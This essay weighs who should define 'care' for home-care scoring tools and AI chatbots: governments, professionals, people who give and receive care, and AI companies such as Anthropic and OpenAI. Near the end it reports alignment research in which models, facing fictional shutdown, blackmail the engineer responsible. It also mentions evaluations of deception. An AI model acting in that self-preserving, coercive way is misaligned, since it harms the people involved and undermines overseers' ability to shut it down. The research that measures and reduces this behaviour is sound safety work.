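Some of what the consultants compared amounted to definitions of care. One option divided care into "service events", each a single type of help on a single occasion, and classified it by what the worker did. Another grouped everything a person received over a period into an "episode" and classified it by that person's needs. The third mixed the two. The consultants preferred the mixture, which scored 243, against 205 for service events and 232 for episodes. They expected a royal commission's findings to determine the final design, so the weights in use today do not come from these scores. But consultants and officials were still working through questions that, on the argument above, elected politicians ought to answer.

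A defender of governments might reply that all governments delegate, and that parliaments leave bridge load calculations to engineers. But engineers who disagree about a load are disagreeing about facts, which is often not true of people who disagree about how much weight to give something in a definition of care.

A better reply is that a government can publish the weights in rules that legislators can amend. Davy points out that eligibility criteria and funding rules are already public, and argues that a scoring system that determines whether someone can safely stay at home should meet at least the same standard. When she wrote, the Australian department had not released its tool's technical specifications or named the people who designed its classification logic.

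To meet that standard, the government would have to publish the questions, the points for each answer, the weights and the thresholds, along with a list of the needs it had left out on purpose. A change to a weight would need to go through the same legal steps as a change to an eligibility rule, with notice and a chance for legislators to reject it. Otherwise a supplier could change the definition of care in a software update. Purchasing contracts could not let suppliers keep the scoring secret, and Mrs Hall would need to see her own answers and what each one added to her total.

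A points system can be appended to a regulation, but legislators cannot usefully debate the thousands of weights that some models learn from data. They could instead set the model's target, the data it may use and the tests it must pass, or require officials to use something simpler.

However, publishing the weights would make it easier to coach people for their assessments, though well-connected families probably find out how the scoring works anyway. Public rules can also be unusable. Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) described American welfare regulations as so encyclopedic and constantly changing that nobody could expect staff to follow any but the most basic. Publishing the weights would still meet most of the objection. A government that keeps them secret can't defend them by appealing to its democratic authority.

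### The case for professionals

The case for letting professionals define care usually starts with the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, although he did not set out to defend frontline staff. He wrote about what he called street-level bureaucrats, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges, who deal with the public directly and have wide discretion over what people get. He argued that their decisions and routines effectively become public policy, whatever the legislature intended.

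Lipsky thought that managers could not remove most of this discretion. Many situations are too complicated to reduce to instructions, and a police officer cannot carry a manual for every confrontation. The public also wants compassion as well as impartiality, so someone has to be there to notice special circumstances. A third reason he gave is that discretion supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker.

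None of this shows that frontline staff should have the authority to define care. People who think they should have it must add further premises, the first of which is that a person's needs are visible in details that no form anticipates. For example, Mrs Hall may tell the assessor that she manages her bath well, and the form has a box for that answer, but a good assessor will see that the bath is full of old magazines and ask again.

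British government guidance once gave care professionals the authority to define need in individual cases. Evans and Harris, in *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, quote a 1991 guide which told practitioners that "the same apparent need may have many different causes". After weighing everyone's views, the practitioner was "responsible for defining the user's need", but still had to work within the council's budget.

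The British Association of Social Workers has made a similar argument about AI. Its head of policy, Luke Geoghegan, said in Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias* that AI misses "tone of voice, humour, body language" and the wider picture of what someone could or should do. He was discussing the generative AI that drafts case notes. Models that process sound and video can now pick up some of these cues, so his criticism applies more reliably to forms than to AI in general.

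Professionals also have training and a licence, and they answer personally for their work. The American Nurses Association's *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (2022) states that nurses remain accountable "even in instances of system or technology failure". The British social workers' guidance likewise places accountability on the person using the tool. If Mrs Hall falls after an assessor has approved too little help, the assessor may have to explain herself to a regulator that can end her career. It is unfair to make her answer for a result she had no power to change. Either she needs the power to replace the system's result in an individual case (an override), or somebody else has to take responsibility for it.

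In practice, the responsibility is often unclear. In 2025 Social Work England, the regulator of social workers in England, commissioned research on AI and summarised it in *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*. The researchers found that it was not always clear whether social workers, their managers or the makers of the software were accountable for the software's outputs. Nursing leaders at a meeting convened by the American Nurses Association (2026) shared this concern, and also worried that nurses who rely too heavily on AI will lose some of their own judgement.

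The professional bodies differ over what role AI should have in care decisions. The Australian College of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* holds that nurses "must always remain the decision maker". In *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, which its board approved in February 2026, the American Academy of Nursing supports AI that assists nurses' judgement without replacing it, and sees a need for clear escalation routes when the two conflict. A roundtable of regulators, senior social workers, academics and people with experience of services took the strictest position, saying that AI should not play any role in decisions about someone's care, according to Social Work England's *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026).

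Many social workers may be less strict. The 2025 research included a survey with 203 responses, 155 of them from social workers. Of all respondents, 83% thought AI could reduce paperwork and 48% were optimistic that it could help with decisions.

Most of these positions concern who decides an individual case. A nurse can remain the decision maker at Mrs Hall's bedside even though a data scientist has already chosen what "care need" means in the software she consults. The American Academy of Nursing addresses this directly by calling for nurse scientists to take part in developing, buying and monitoring AI products, the stages at which people set most of the definition.

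The remaining premise is that discretion lets workers correct the result when a rule produces the wrong one. The American care form with no field for an amputation would have done much less harm if the assessor could have corrected the result. Workers still have to use judgement when such corrections are banned. Evans and Harris argue that more rules may create more discretion, because workers have to decide which rule applies. If a person with mental health problems refuses to go into hospital, a social worker may interpret this as a refusal of necessary treatment, which falls under one law, or as a request for help at home, which falls under another.

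Similarly, an assessor who cannot change Mrs Hall's total can still enter a 4 for bodily help where a stricter colleague would enter a 3. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), Rae accepted that this stage involves judgement, contrasting "subjective clinical data collection" with the "objective application" of the rules. A ban on overrides may therefore push disagreement into the data, where it is hard to detect. Letting assessors override the total openly, with written reasons, would at least leave a record of the disagreement.

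### Objections to professional authority

One problem is that assessors differ from one another. A 1999 study described by Evans and Harris found that three social work teams in one local authority had no common approach to deciding who could have an assessment. Baldwin found that social workers used priority systems inconsistently, which undermined a policy of concentrating on people with the greatest need. Lipsky warned that frontline workers at their worst give in to favouritism and stereotyping. He gave the example of prison guards who file damaging reports on inmates for "silent insolence", which may consist of a dirty look.

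Defenders of discretion can reply that some of this variation is a proper response to differences that no form records, and that training, shared guidelines and second opinions can reduce the rest. They can add that under fixed rules, the answers assessors enter still vary. These points are true, but rules may still reduce unequal treatment without abolishing it. Whether they do depends on the particular system, and a later section looks at research comparing rules with judgement.

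Evans and Harris conclude that discretion is neither good nor bad in itself and comes in degrees. They also warn that politicians can use it to avoid blame. For example, a parliament might promise care to everyone who needs it, fund half of that care, and leave assessors to turn people away. Politicians can use software in much the same way. Davy mentions the term "agency laundering" for avoiding responsibility for a morally serious decision by attributing it to an algorithm.

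Professionals can also be paternalistic, which was Morris's complaint about care. The 1991 guidance, in which the practitioner defines the user's need, comes close to making paternalism official policy. Baldwin found that care managers failed to involve the people they were assessing and concentrated on their carers. Lipsky explained that people rarely push back because they usually cannot choose a different agency, and because demanding their rights risks antagonising the worker who controls their services.

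Social work leaders reply that good practice now means working with people. Writing as chair of the British Association of Social Workers in *AI, Social Work, and Our Shared Future*, Ross supported standards that professionals and service users produce together. She also asked whether the law should protect a right to a human decision. Such a right might protect Mrs Hall from a score that nobody can explain, but it would not protect her from a human who has already decided that she belongs in a care home. She would be better protected if she could see the assessor's reasons, add her own account and appeal to someone else.

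Professions also have their own interests. Lipsky observed that street-level workers try to keep and expand their autonomy. The American Academy of Nursing wants policies that promote "nursing practice autonomy" and protect nurses' licensure, alongside others on patient safety. The British Association of Social Workers says that employers should not use AI to justify redundancies or bigger caseloads. An executive of the English regulator wrote in *Innovation, AI and social work practice* (Social Work with Adults, 2026) that no amount of AI can replace the qualities that make social work unique.

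A claim can be true even if the people making it benefit from it. Smaller caseloads are good for social workers and probably good for Mrs Hall too. Governments also have an interest in spending less, and software companies in selling software, so it makes more sense to ask which claims can be checked. Researchers can test whether nurses notice needs that a form misses. It is much harder to see what evidence could show that nothing will ever replace a nurse's judgement, and nurses are not the best judges of that claim because their jobs depend on it.

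### Who has the last word

Supporters of government authority and of professional authority agree on a good deal. Rae insisted that a trained human always carries out the assessment. Lipsky acknowledged that politicians and senior officials set benefit levels and eligibility categories, and the nursing and social work bodies do not claim the power to set budgets.

Evans and Harris use Ronald Dworkin's distinction between three senses of discretion. In a weak sense, an official has discretion if she must use judgement to apply a standard, such as when deciding how much help Mrs Hall needs in the bath. In a second sense, she has the final say on a decision within the rules. In the strongest sense, she chooses the criteria herself. Rae's position leaves assessors plenty of judgement in applying the standard, and few professionals ask to choose all the criteria, so the disagreement is about who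 has the final say.

The two views conflict when an assessor has entered accurate answers, the software has applied the rule correctly, and she still thinks the result is wrong. Rae proposed a procedure for such cases in July 2026. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing interview, he said the assessment organisation could refer a case to the head of the department, who would have discretion to decide it. Clinicians could object, but a senior official would make the final decision. If care professionals had authority instead, the assessor would decide and record her reasons, and officials could review the decision afterwards.

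How much this matters depends on why the result seems wrong. If the form has no way to record that Mrs Hall's falls happen at night, an assessor who adds hours for that reason is serving the purpose of the rule, and a government has little reason to stop her. But if legislators deliberately gave companionship a weight of zero and the assessor adds hours because Mrs Hall is lonely, the assessor has replaced a public decision about what care includes with her own, and other people may get less help as a result. Supporters of government authority would let the rule stand until someone with public responsibility changes it or grants an exception. Supporters of professional authority would let the assessor decide, because she has met Mrs Hall and will have to answer for what happens to her.

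## The view that people who give and receive care should set the definition

Supporters of this view think Mrs Hall, her daughter and the worker who washes her should help choose the assessment questions and decide how much each answer counts. If officials or assessors have the last word, Mrs Hall only answers the questions and waits for the result. The supporters' arguments are based on legitimacy, knowledge and power, and they do not all favour the same people or justify the same amount of authority.

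### The argument from legitimacy

The most careful version of the case comes from Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*. Their main example is wellbeing, but they also list quality of care among the value-laden things that researchers measure. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Measuring a thick concept requires value judgements.
2. If people can use the measure to change other people's lives, those judgements need legitimacy, meaning something that justifies the power involved.
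3. Co-production, in which researchers, service providers and the people affected share power and responsibility, supplies that legitimacy better than the alternatives do.

The first premise holds for the people who write definitions, though one could challenge it by treating "care" as a purely descriptive term. The philosopher Ernest Nagel argued in 1961 that a scientist can report that an animal is anaemic by an agreed standard without endorsing the standard. Likewise, a council could report that Mrs Hall scores 3.2 on its scale without claiming anything about what she needs. Nagel's distinction describes the assessor's job fairly well. It describes the form designer's job poorly, because the council built the scale to decide who gets help, and somebody had to judge which facts belong on it.

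For the second premise, Alexandrova and Fabian give the example of British research that identified mental illness as the strongest determinant of life satisfaction and recommended a talking therapy as the most cost-effective response. A government could then make the therapy a condition of unemployment benefit. A care-need score affects people more directly, because it sets their hours of care. Alexandrova and Fabian allow exceptions, including cases where a result holds on any reasonable definition. Someone who needs constant help with everything would get the larger care package under almost any weights, but the choice of definition matters a great deal to people whose place in the queue depends on the weights.

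A minister might accept all this but say that elections already provide the legitimacy. Alexandrova and Fabian think elections and parliaments are badly suited to work as detailed as measurement. That seems right about drafting a questionnaire, but a parliament could still approve or reject a definition that others had drafted.

The third premise rests on objections to the alternatives. One alternative is for researchers to turn "care need" into a technical term that means whatever the form measures. Alexandrova and Fabian object that this evades responsibility for foreseeable misuse, and officials would probably still read the score as a measure of need. Another is for experts to choose a definition and defend it by their own values. The objection is that knowledge of what makes a life go well is spread among many people, and a theory with a distinguished history may still conflict with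 the values of the people whose lives it is used to measure. Some measures are democratic only in name. Supporters of life-satisfaction surveys call them democratic because respondents decide for themselves what matters, but nobody asked the respondents whether a score out of ten represents their view.

Under co-production, everyone can comment on everything, but each group knows more about some parts of the job. People who use a service know most about what the concept should include, and know what it is like to fill in the questionnaire. Academics know the rival theories and how to build a scale. Staff know whether the questionnaire is too long or likely to offend.

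Alexandrova and Fabian tried this with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that wanted to measure "thriving" among people in financial hardship. A survey in the charity's newsletter drew 1,550 responses. A working group of charity staff, academics and people who had experienced sudden financial insecurity then conducted 23 interviews with one another and agreed on a theory of thriving. Another 12 people with experience of hardship examined it at a workshop, and most of their suggestions concerned its wording. The project paid these participants the equivalent of the London living wage. By the time the paper appeared, the group had a definition and some draft questions but no validated scale. The exercise is decent evidence that such a group can agree on what a concept covers, but much weaker evidence on whether the group could have agreed how much weight to give each part.

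In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge (2025) doubts that a group could build a sound scale around its own values. His evidence is the history of earthquake measurement. Early scales ranked earthquakes by effects that residents reported, such as general panic. These scales helped people map danger, but the gap between levels III and V need not equal the gap between V and VII, so nobody could add or subtract the results. From 1935, seismologists developed scales that gave each earthquake a single number, and they eventually tied that number to the physical event at the source. They succeeded by setting aside what residents cared about, but the new number was of little use for predicting where shaking would do harm.

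The example also partly supports the other side, because seismologists later revived the older kind of scale to reduce risk. A council needs a defensible order of priority more than a science of care. But Ohnesorge's point counts against weighted totals. Adding up Mrs Hall's scores assumes that going from 2 to 4 for supervision means as much as going from 6 to 8, and participants cannot make that true by agreeing to it.

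### What people who live with care know

Another, less political argument for co-production is that people who live with care notice things that others miss. In *Attentiveness in Long-Term Care AI*, Emmer De Albuquerque Green (2026), who also publishes as Caroline Green, describes a care worker at the end of a twelve-hour night shift who has just spent an hour on paperwork that a new AI transcription tool was supposed to handle. A dashboard shows that the tool saves time, but nobody asked the worker what she needed.

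In a 2007 book, the philosopher Miranda Fricker described two ways of wronging people as knowers. One is testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives someone too little credibility because of a prejudice about people like her. Suppose Mrs Hall says clearly that one of the workers handles her roughly. The assessor doesn't believe her, assuming that women of 86 get muddled, and writes "seems confused" and moves on.

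Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people lack a shared idea for someone's experience because her group has had little part in shaping shared ideas. One of Fricker's examples is Carmita Wood, who left her job at an American university in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. "Sexual harassment" was not yet an established term. When Wood claimed unemployment benefit, she had to state on a form why she had left. She gave her reasons as personal, and the claim failed.

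Something similar could happen in home care. Suppose eleven different strangers come to wash Mrs Hall in one month, and she starts saying no. The visit log has only two options, "care completed" and "care refused", so her record soon describes her as a woman who refuses care. The care workers can't record that she objects to undressing in front of somebody new every few days. On Fricker's account, this gap is unjust if it exists because people like Mrs Hall have had little say in how others describe them. Someone with an illness that medicine does not yet understand may also lack words for it, but that may only be bad luck.

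The two wrongs need different remedies. Training might teach an assessor to take Mrs Hall seriously, but it would not add a missing field to the form. A survey might not find it either, because people can't easily report something they have no words for. They may need time to compare experiences. The Social Care Institute for Excellence's *Generative AI and ‘Data For People’* (2025) describes projects that used a small design team and three online workshops, with reading and a briefing beforehand. The first session was for sharing hopes and fears. Even so, a common difficulty was that experts who "speak a different language" tended to dominate the conversation.

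This is a strong argument for listening to Mrs Hall, but it supports giving her only limited authority. A nurse may recognise an early pressure sore on Mrs Hall's heel before Mrs Hall feels anything. She can also know her own care very well and still be wrong about what the man next door needs.

### The argument from power

*AI companies are adopting ‘care language’*, a July 2026 article by Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Donald Macaskill and Anna Steffeney, argues that societies have long undervalued caregivers, many of whom are women, and kept them out of politics. It says that some of the world's most powerful companies, which men dominate, now speak with caregivers' moral authority. Macaskill runs Scottish Care, which represents care providers, and Steffeney heads FamTech.org, an American technology hub for the care economy. The article also accuses companies of "care-washing", which the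 next section discusses.

The premise about caregivers has some support. Eurocarers' *Integrating Artificial Intelligence within Informal Care and Long-Term Care* (2024) reports that women make up 81% of the European Union's long-term care workforce, and links the sector's staff shortages to irregular hours, heavy workloads and other poor conditions. Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney fear that companies and governments will take credit for caring while giving caregivers even fewer resources, on the theory that AI can meet their needs. They concede that the new language might instead draw attention to the value of caregiving.

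The usual remedy for undervalued work is better pay, so the argument for putting caregivers at the centre of design needs another step. That step is probably that the definition of care affects pay. If a contract counts washing as care but not conversation, a worker who stays to talk to a client does so unpaid.

The argument also gives less support to people who receive care, who may have even less power. A care worker may have little standing in society but still have a good deal of power over the person they care for. *Care, Autonomy, and Technology Workshop Report* (Salem, Hertog and colleagues, 2023) found that state bodies decide which technology to buy, although they have the least contact with the people who will live with it. Carers have more contact and some choice of products. People receiving care have the fewest ways to influence these decisions, and some cannot refuse the technology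 at all.

### What proponents have built

The Oxford project on generative AI in adult social care began in February 2024, when representatives of thirty organisations and individuals met at the university. Their statement, published by the Institute for Ethics in AI (2024), called for a co-produced vision of care, including a definition of care that recognises human rights and trusting relationships. Most of the organisations that endorsed it were care providers, software suppliers and sector bodies.

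The project then brought in more people who use and provide care. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care* (2025) reports that more than 70 individuals and organisations took part. People with lived experience, care workers, care providers and technology suppliers had separate working groups, which produced their own statements, guidance or pledges. Another group scrutinised the results, and the whole collaboration settled the definition at a meeting. Emmer De Albuquerque Green's later account gives a figure of more than 100 representatives, over 50 of whom attended the final assembly. People often missing from such projects produced two related documents. Frontline workers from England, Wales and Scotland set out their expectations in the Careworkers’ Charity's *Careworkers’ guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use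 of AI* (2024). Unpaid carers and people who draw on care co-produced Think Local Act Personal's *Principles and priorities for the responsible use of Generative AI* (2025).

Under the agreed definition, responsible use of AI "supports and does not undermine, harm or unfairly breach" the fundamental values of care, which include human rights, independence, choice and control, dignity, equality and wellbeing. Accompanying principles cover eleven areas, such as training and human contact, and people can use a set of "I" and "we" statements to check whether a particular use is responsible.

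The definition is explicit, so people can argue with it, but it is far from operational. A movement sensor in Mrs Hall's bathroom might help her stay independent but offend her dignity, and the definition does not rank the two. The word "unfairly" implies that some breaches are fair, so somebody still has to decide which.

Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Reinmund and colleagues presented a version of this work in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in the provision of long-term care* (*The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, February 2026). They argue that policymakers usually start from a perceived problem, such as a staff shortage, and look for tasks to automate. They would instead start from the values of care and ask how AI might support or threaten them, an approach they call "care-centric". The article is a Personal View, a journal format for argued opinion, so it is not evidence that starting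 from values improves care.

The government has taken some notice. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), published in September, directs care providers to the Oxford guidance. In November the Department for Education issued further, non-statutory guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). The title of the press release, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), is close to the framing that the Lancet article criticises. Research meant to inform future guidance also leans towards people who sell and buy the technology. Lacey's *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (2026) reports discussions with suppliers, sector partners and local authority participants.

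The Caregiving AI Responsibility Initiative, which Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI runs with FamTech.org, aims to produce something more enforceable. It is developing a governance framework for the most advanced AI models used in caregiving. It plans to turn the framework into minimum standards for reducing risk, which companies could adopt and others could hold them to.

*Civic AI*, by Emmer De Albuquerque Green and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, is more ambitious. It proposes many small AI systems that a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off, in place of one powerful system for everyone. Tang (2026) explains that its six design principles draw on Tronto's ethics of care. The first five (attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness and solidarity) are moral qualities from Tronto's phases of care. The sixth, symbiosis, treats AI as a good that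 communities share. For Mrs Hall, attentiveness might mean that someone asks her and the worker what is going wrong before the council buys any software. Responsiveness might mean checking how she found the software and changing it if she found it unpleasant.

The principles leave each community to work out its own definition of care. One opening premise of the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI Conference* was that people can find common ground despite their differences. If care is essentially contested, that common ground may be too abstract to decide how many hours of care anyone gets. Tang's example is a citizens' deliberation in Taiwan that preceded a 94% fall in scam advertisements impersonating people, but people can agree that fraud is bad much more easily than they can agree on whether keeping someone company counts as care.

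### Objections and replies

People who give care and people who receive it can want opposite things. Salem and colleagues note that care has always involved negotiation, for example between workers' labour rights and the needs of the people they look after. Mrs Hall may want the same worker at seven every morning, while the worker wants weekends off. Her daughter may want a camera in the hallway that Mrs Hall would hate. The Oxford project recorded its disagreements and let each group publish its own document, but a scoring system has to return one answer. A co-produced definition therefore needs a rule for settling conflicts. For instance, the rule could let Mrs Hall decide what happens to her body and in her home, and let workers refuse conditions that endanger them. It still would not settle who gets the last available hour of help.

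The frailest people are the hardest to include. Oxford's working groups met three to five times, and someone with advanced dementia could not have taken part. Organisers can visit people at home, pay for independent advocates, watch how someone responds to being washed, and ask people with early dementia what they would want later. Relatives can also speak for the person, although an exhausted relative has interests of their own. Supporters of this view can fairly add that ministers and nurses also make decisions for people with advanced dementia without their agreement. This argument is stronger against ministers than nurses, who at least see how the person reacts to care.

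Those who do take part may be unrepresentative. Anyone could join the Oxford collaboration, but people who accept open invitations tend to have time, confidence and an interest in the subject. Alexandrova and Fabian used surveys to reach beyond their small working group, though only people already in touch with the charity would have seen them. One reply is that a group looking for gaps in a form needs varied experience more than a statistical sample. One person who has been washed by eleven strangers in a month is enough to reveal a question missing from the form. This reply doesn't apply to setting weights, where it matters how many people share a view.

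Good participation is also slow and expensive, as Emmer De Albuquerque Green acknowledges. Collaborators on the Oxford project worried that organisations rarely follow the principles of co-production. Alexandrova and Fabian warn that special interests can use participation to appear legitimate. This was a real risk in the Oxford collaboration because it included software suppliers, and the steering group had special terms for private technology companies to stop them gaining an unfair commercial advantage.

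Taxpayers also have a claim. Ohnesorge describes the philosopher Andrew Schroeder's view that value judgements in measurement should generally follow the values of the whole public or its elected representatives, because tailoring them to particular groups could damage trust in science. For care, this would stop current users and workers from writing a definition that everyone else has to fund. Alexandrova and Fabian partly answer this by counting as stakeholders everyone a project could foreseeably benefit or harm, which would seem to include taxpayers, many of whom will eventually need care themselves. Users and carers could also define care while politicians set the budget, but the two jobs overlap because weights determine who gets help even when the budget is fixed.

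Alexandrova and Fabian concede that their method may not suit national statistics, where the population is large and varied and the measure has no single purpose. A national formula for home care has a clearer purpose, but it covers a similarly varied population. Their argument is therefore most convincing for a single council or care provider. For a national formula, it supports a smaller role for people who give and receive care. They would draft the list of needs and test the form, and elected politicians would vote on the weights.

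## The view that the companies building AI may write the definition

A home-care formula commits public money, so a government has to be involved, whereas a chatbot company needs no budget vote. If Mrs Hall types at two in the morning that she hasn't spoken to anyone since Tuesday, a chatbot answers within seconds. The company that trained the model has largely decided what a good answer looks like. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, have each published a long document about how they want their models to behave, and both documents use the word "care".

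### What the companies have written

Anthropic published a constitution for its chatbot Claude in January 2026. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, Joe Carlsmith wrote substantial parts, and several Claude models contributed. *Claude's Constitution* says Claude's help should come from "deep and genuine care for users' overall flourishing, without being paternalistic or dishonest" and should respect "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life".

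Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for computer code, for example, may be happy never to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship does them good, not out of compulsion.

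OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, issued a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The document has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model acts with care when it considers the situation of everyone its actions affect, follows the relevant social and professional norms, and produces "work people can rely on".

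The two companies mean different things by "care". Anthropic's version concerns motive and the whole of a person's life, and resembles what Mrs Hall's daughter wants from a care worker. OpenAI's is closer to the lawyer's duty of care, since a professional can do everything on its list without feeling anything. Anthropic worries that people may rely on the chatbot too much, while OpenAI's definition includes giving them something reliable. (OpenAI also tests its models for emotional reliance, as described below.) *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws a similar contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. Rules are easier to check, and Askell and Carlsmith accept that relying on judgement makes behaviour somewhat less predictable. They think judgement works better, though, in cases nobody foresaw.

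Both companies reject paternalism, which was the disability movement's main complaint about care. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks "paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its guess about her later decision as a decision she has made. Anthropic leaves slightly more room for inference, because it says Claude should avoid fostering dependence where it "can reasonably infer" that this isn't in the person's interest. If Mrs Hall says she is content with a chatbot for company, a model trained on OpenAI's text might raise the subject once and drop it, whereas Claude might keep asking about her neighbours.

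These definitions can change quickly. The October rewrite removed most of OpenAI's guidance on style, and Mowshowitz found that it also removed wording about kindness and a section headed "love humanity", although some of that section's content survives. He objects that loving humanity was never a matter of style. Askell and Carlsmith expect important changes to their own document, which they call "a perpetual work in progress".

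### How a principle becomes an answer

The company has to train the chatbot until it tends to answer as the document describes, because the chatbot does not normally look up the relevant paragraph when Mrs Hall types. At each stage of training, a person or another model has to interpret what care requires. Anthropic's principle about emotional support shows how many interpreters there can be.

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of human writing. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then has a language model write documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well. Claude learns from these much as it learned from the earlier text. Some of the stories show a character setting healthy boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Another model is therefore the first to interpret the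 constitution, following instructions that Anthropic's researchers wrote.

Example conversations come next. For one set, the researchers divided the constitution into sections and had Claude invent users with difficult problems. Claude drafted and improved each user's message and wrote an answer. It then reviewed the whole exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better. If Anthropic made a conversation with a lonely widow this way, Claude's reading of the constitution would determine how much comfort she got before her daughter came up. Anthropic's staff choose the method and can change it. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the team that develops the training data also tries to put the "ideal 'assistant' persona" into practice.

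People or models then rate alternative answers. Developers commonly use these ratings to train a preference model, which scores new answers. The chatbot is then trained with the score as a reward, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the raters see two replies to Mrs Hall, a long affectionate one and a short one asking whether she might ring her daughter in the morning. If they usually prefer the first, the chatbot will learn to be affectionate, even though the constitution also values her other sources of support. Kutasov and colleagues found that the preference model Anthropic used at the time performed poorly on the ethical dilemmas in their experiments. They also say developers still need a way to keep rewards consistent with the constitution.

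OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT for which more than 170 mental health experts helped the model to recognise distress, "respond with care" and guide people towards real-world support. OpenAI also introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance. Responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour dropped by 65–80%. The experts gave advice, but this figure compares responses with OpenAI's own description of good behaviour, so it means little to anyone who disagrees with that description.

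Finally, a business that builds a product on the model adds its own instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within what developers allow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect a business's right to make "reasonable product decisions without requiring justification". A home-care agency could presumably restrict an app to visit times and medication reminders. If Mrs Hall then told the app she was lonely, it might reply with one polite sentence and the office phone number.

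The constitution is a systematized concept in the framework for separating ideas from measurements, while the preference model and the tests are the instruments. The constitution is public, but outsiders see much less of the instruments. Anthropic also writes narrower guidelines, for example on where to draw lines in psychological advice, and says it may use some of them in training without publishing them widely.

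### The case for company authority

A general assistant has to act on some view of what is good for its users. Suppose Mrs Hall asks for help cancelling Thursday's lunch club because she is tired. The assistant could cancel it, ask whether she is sure, or suggest going for half an hour. Even if it simply cancels, it assumes that getting what she asks for is good for her. No ministry could write a rule for every such request. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives a related reason for updating the spec, which is that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

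This shows that somebody has to supply a view, but not that it should be the company. Supporters of company authority need a further premise, and the best candidate is that developers understand how training works. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a company training Claude always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this doesn't serve the person. Claude might learn more broadly that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A well-meaning regulator could easily write that rule. But understanding how a rule will affect a model is different from knowing what lonely people need. A company could explain the likely effects of training while clinicians and people like Mrs Hall decide what the training should aim at.

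Companies can also test and revise quickly. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes giving Claude the job of training other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including deception and privacy violations. Claude found improvements for all ten without making the models less capable. A council waiting for its software contract to end can't test and revise this quickly. But speed helps most when everyone agrees on what counts as failure. When the definition of care is in dispute, speed also lets a company change that definition without the notice or legislative scrutiny that a public rule could require.

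Another argument is that critics can respond to a published text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that more people can "understand, and help shape", and Constantin reports that the company has asked the public where they disagree with the new version. Mowshowitz could make his complaint about "love humanity" only because he could compare the two versions line by line. The Australian assessment tool discussed earlier gave its critics much less to respond to, although it determines how much public funding people get. But publishing a text does not oblige a company to listen, and Lawfare, a legal publication, lists who may shape the constitution among the things that will determine its significance. A later section examines what public input has changed.

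Finally, users can choose among products. Someone who finds one chatbot preachy can try another, which is much easier than replacing a government minister. Choice works well for confident adults who buy their own apps, but it does little for Mrs Hall if her home-care agency picked the app. Salem and colleagues found that people receiving care have the least influence over such purchases. Choice also tends to favour whatever people enjoy in the first week, which may include flattery, and people who have come to depend on a chatbot are badly placed to decide to leave it.

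Together, these arguments justify companies in writing defaults for general products, where the view of what is good for users would otherwise be left unwritten. They are a much weaker case for giving a company the final say once its model becomes part of a care service.

### Whether the written values take hold

If training does not reliably make a model behave as the text describes, a good written definition may do little for Mrs Hall. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals", and Constantin quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

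Kutasov and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, provide the most detailed evidence. They started from fictional scenarios in which a model has a goal and an unethical way of achieving it. In one, the model learns from emails that the man about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. The researchers further trained older models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and compared how often each version misbehaved.

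Researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios very similar to the tests. Misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also reasoned openly about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The model seemed to learn more from the reasons than from the actions.

In a third dataset, users brought their own ethical dilemmas and the AI gave advice in line with the constitution, but the AI itself never faced temptation. With only 3 million tokens (fragments of words), this dataset matched the best result from 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and it did better on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. The final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, was crucial. Without it, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

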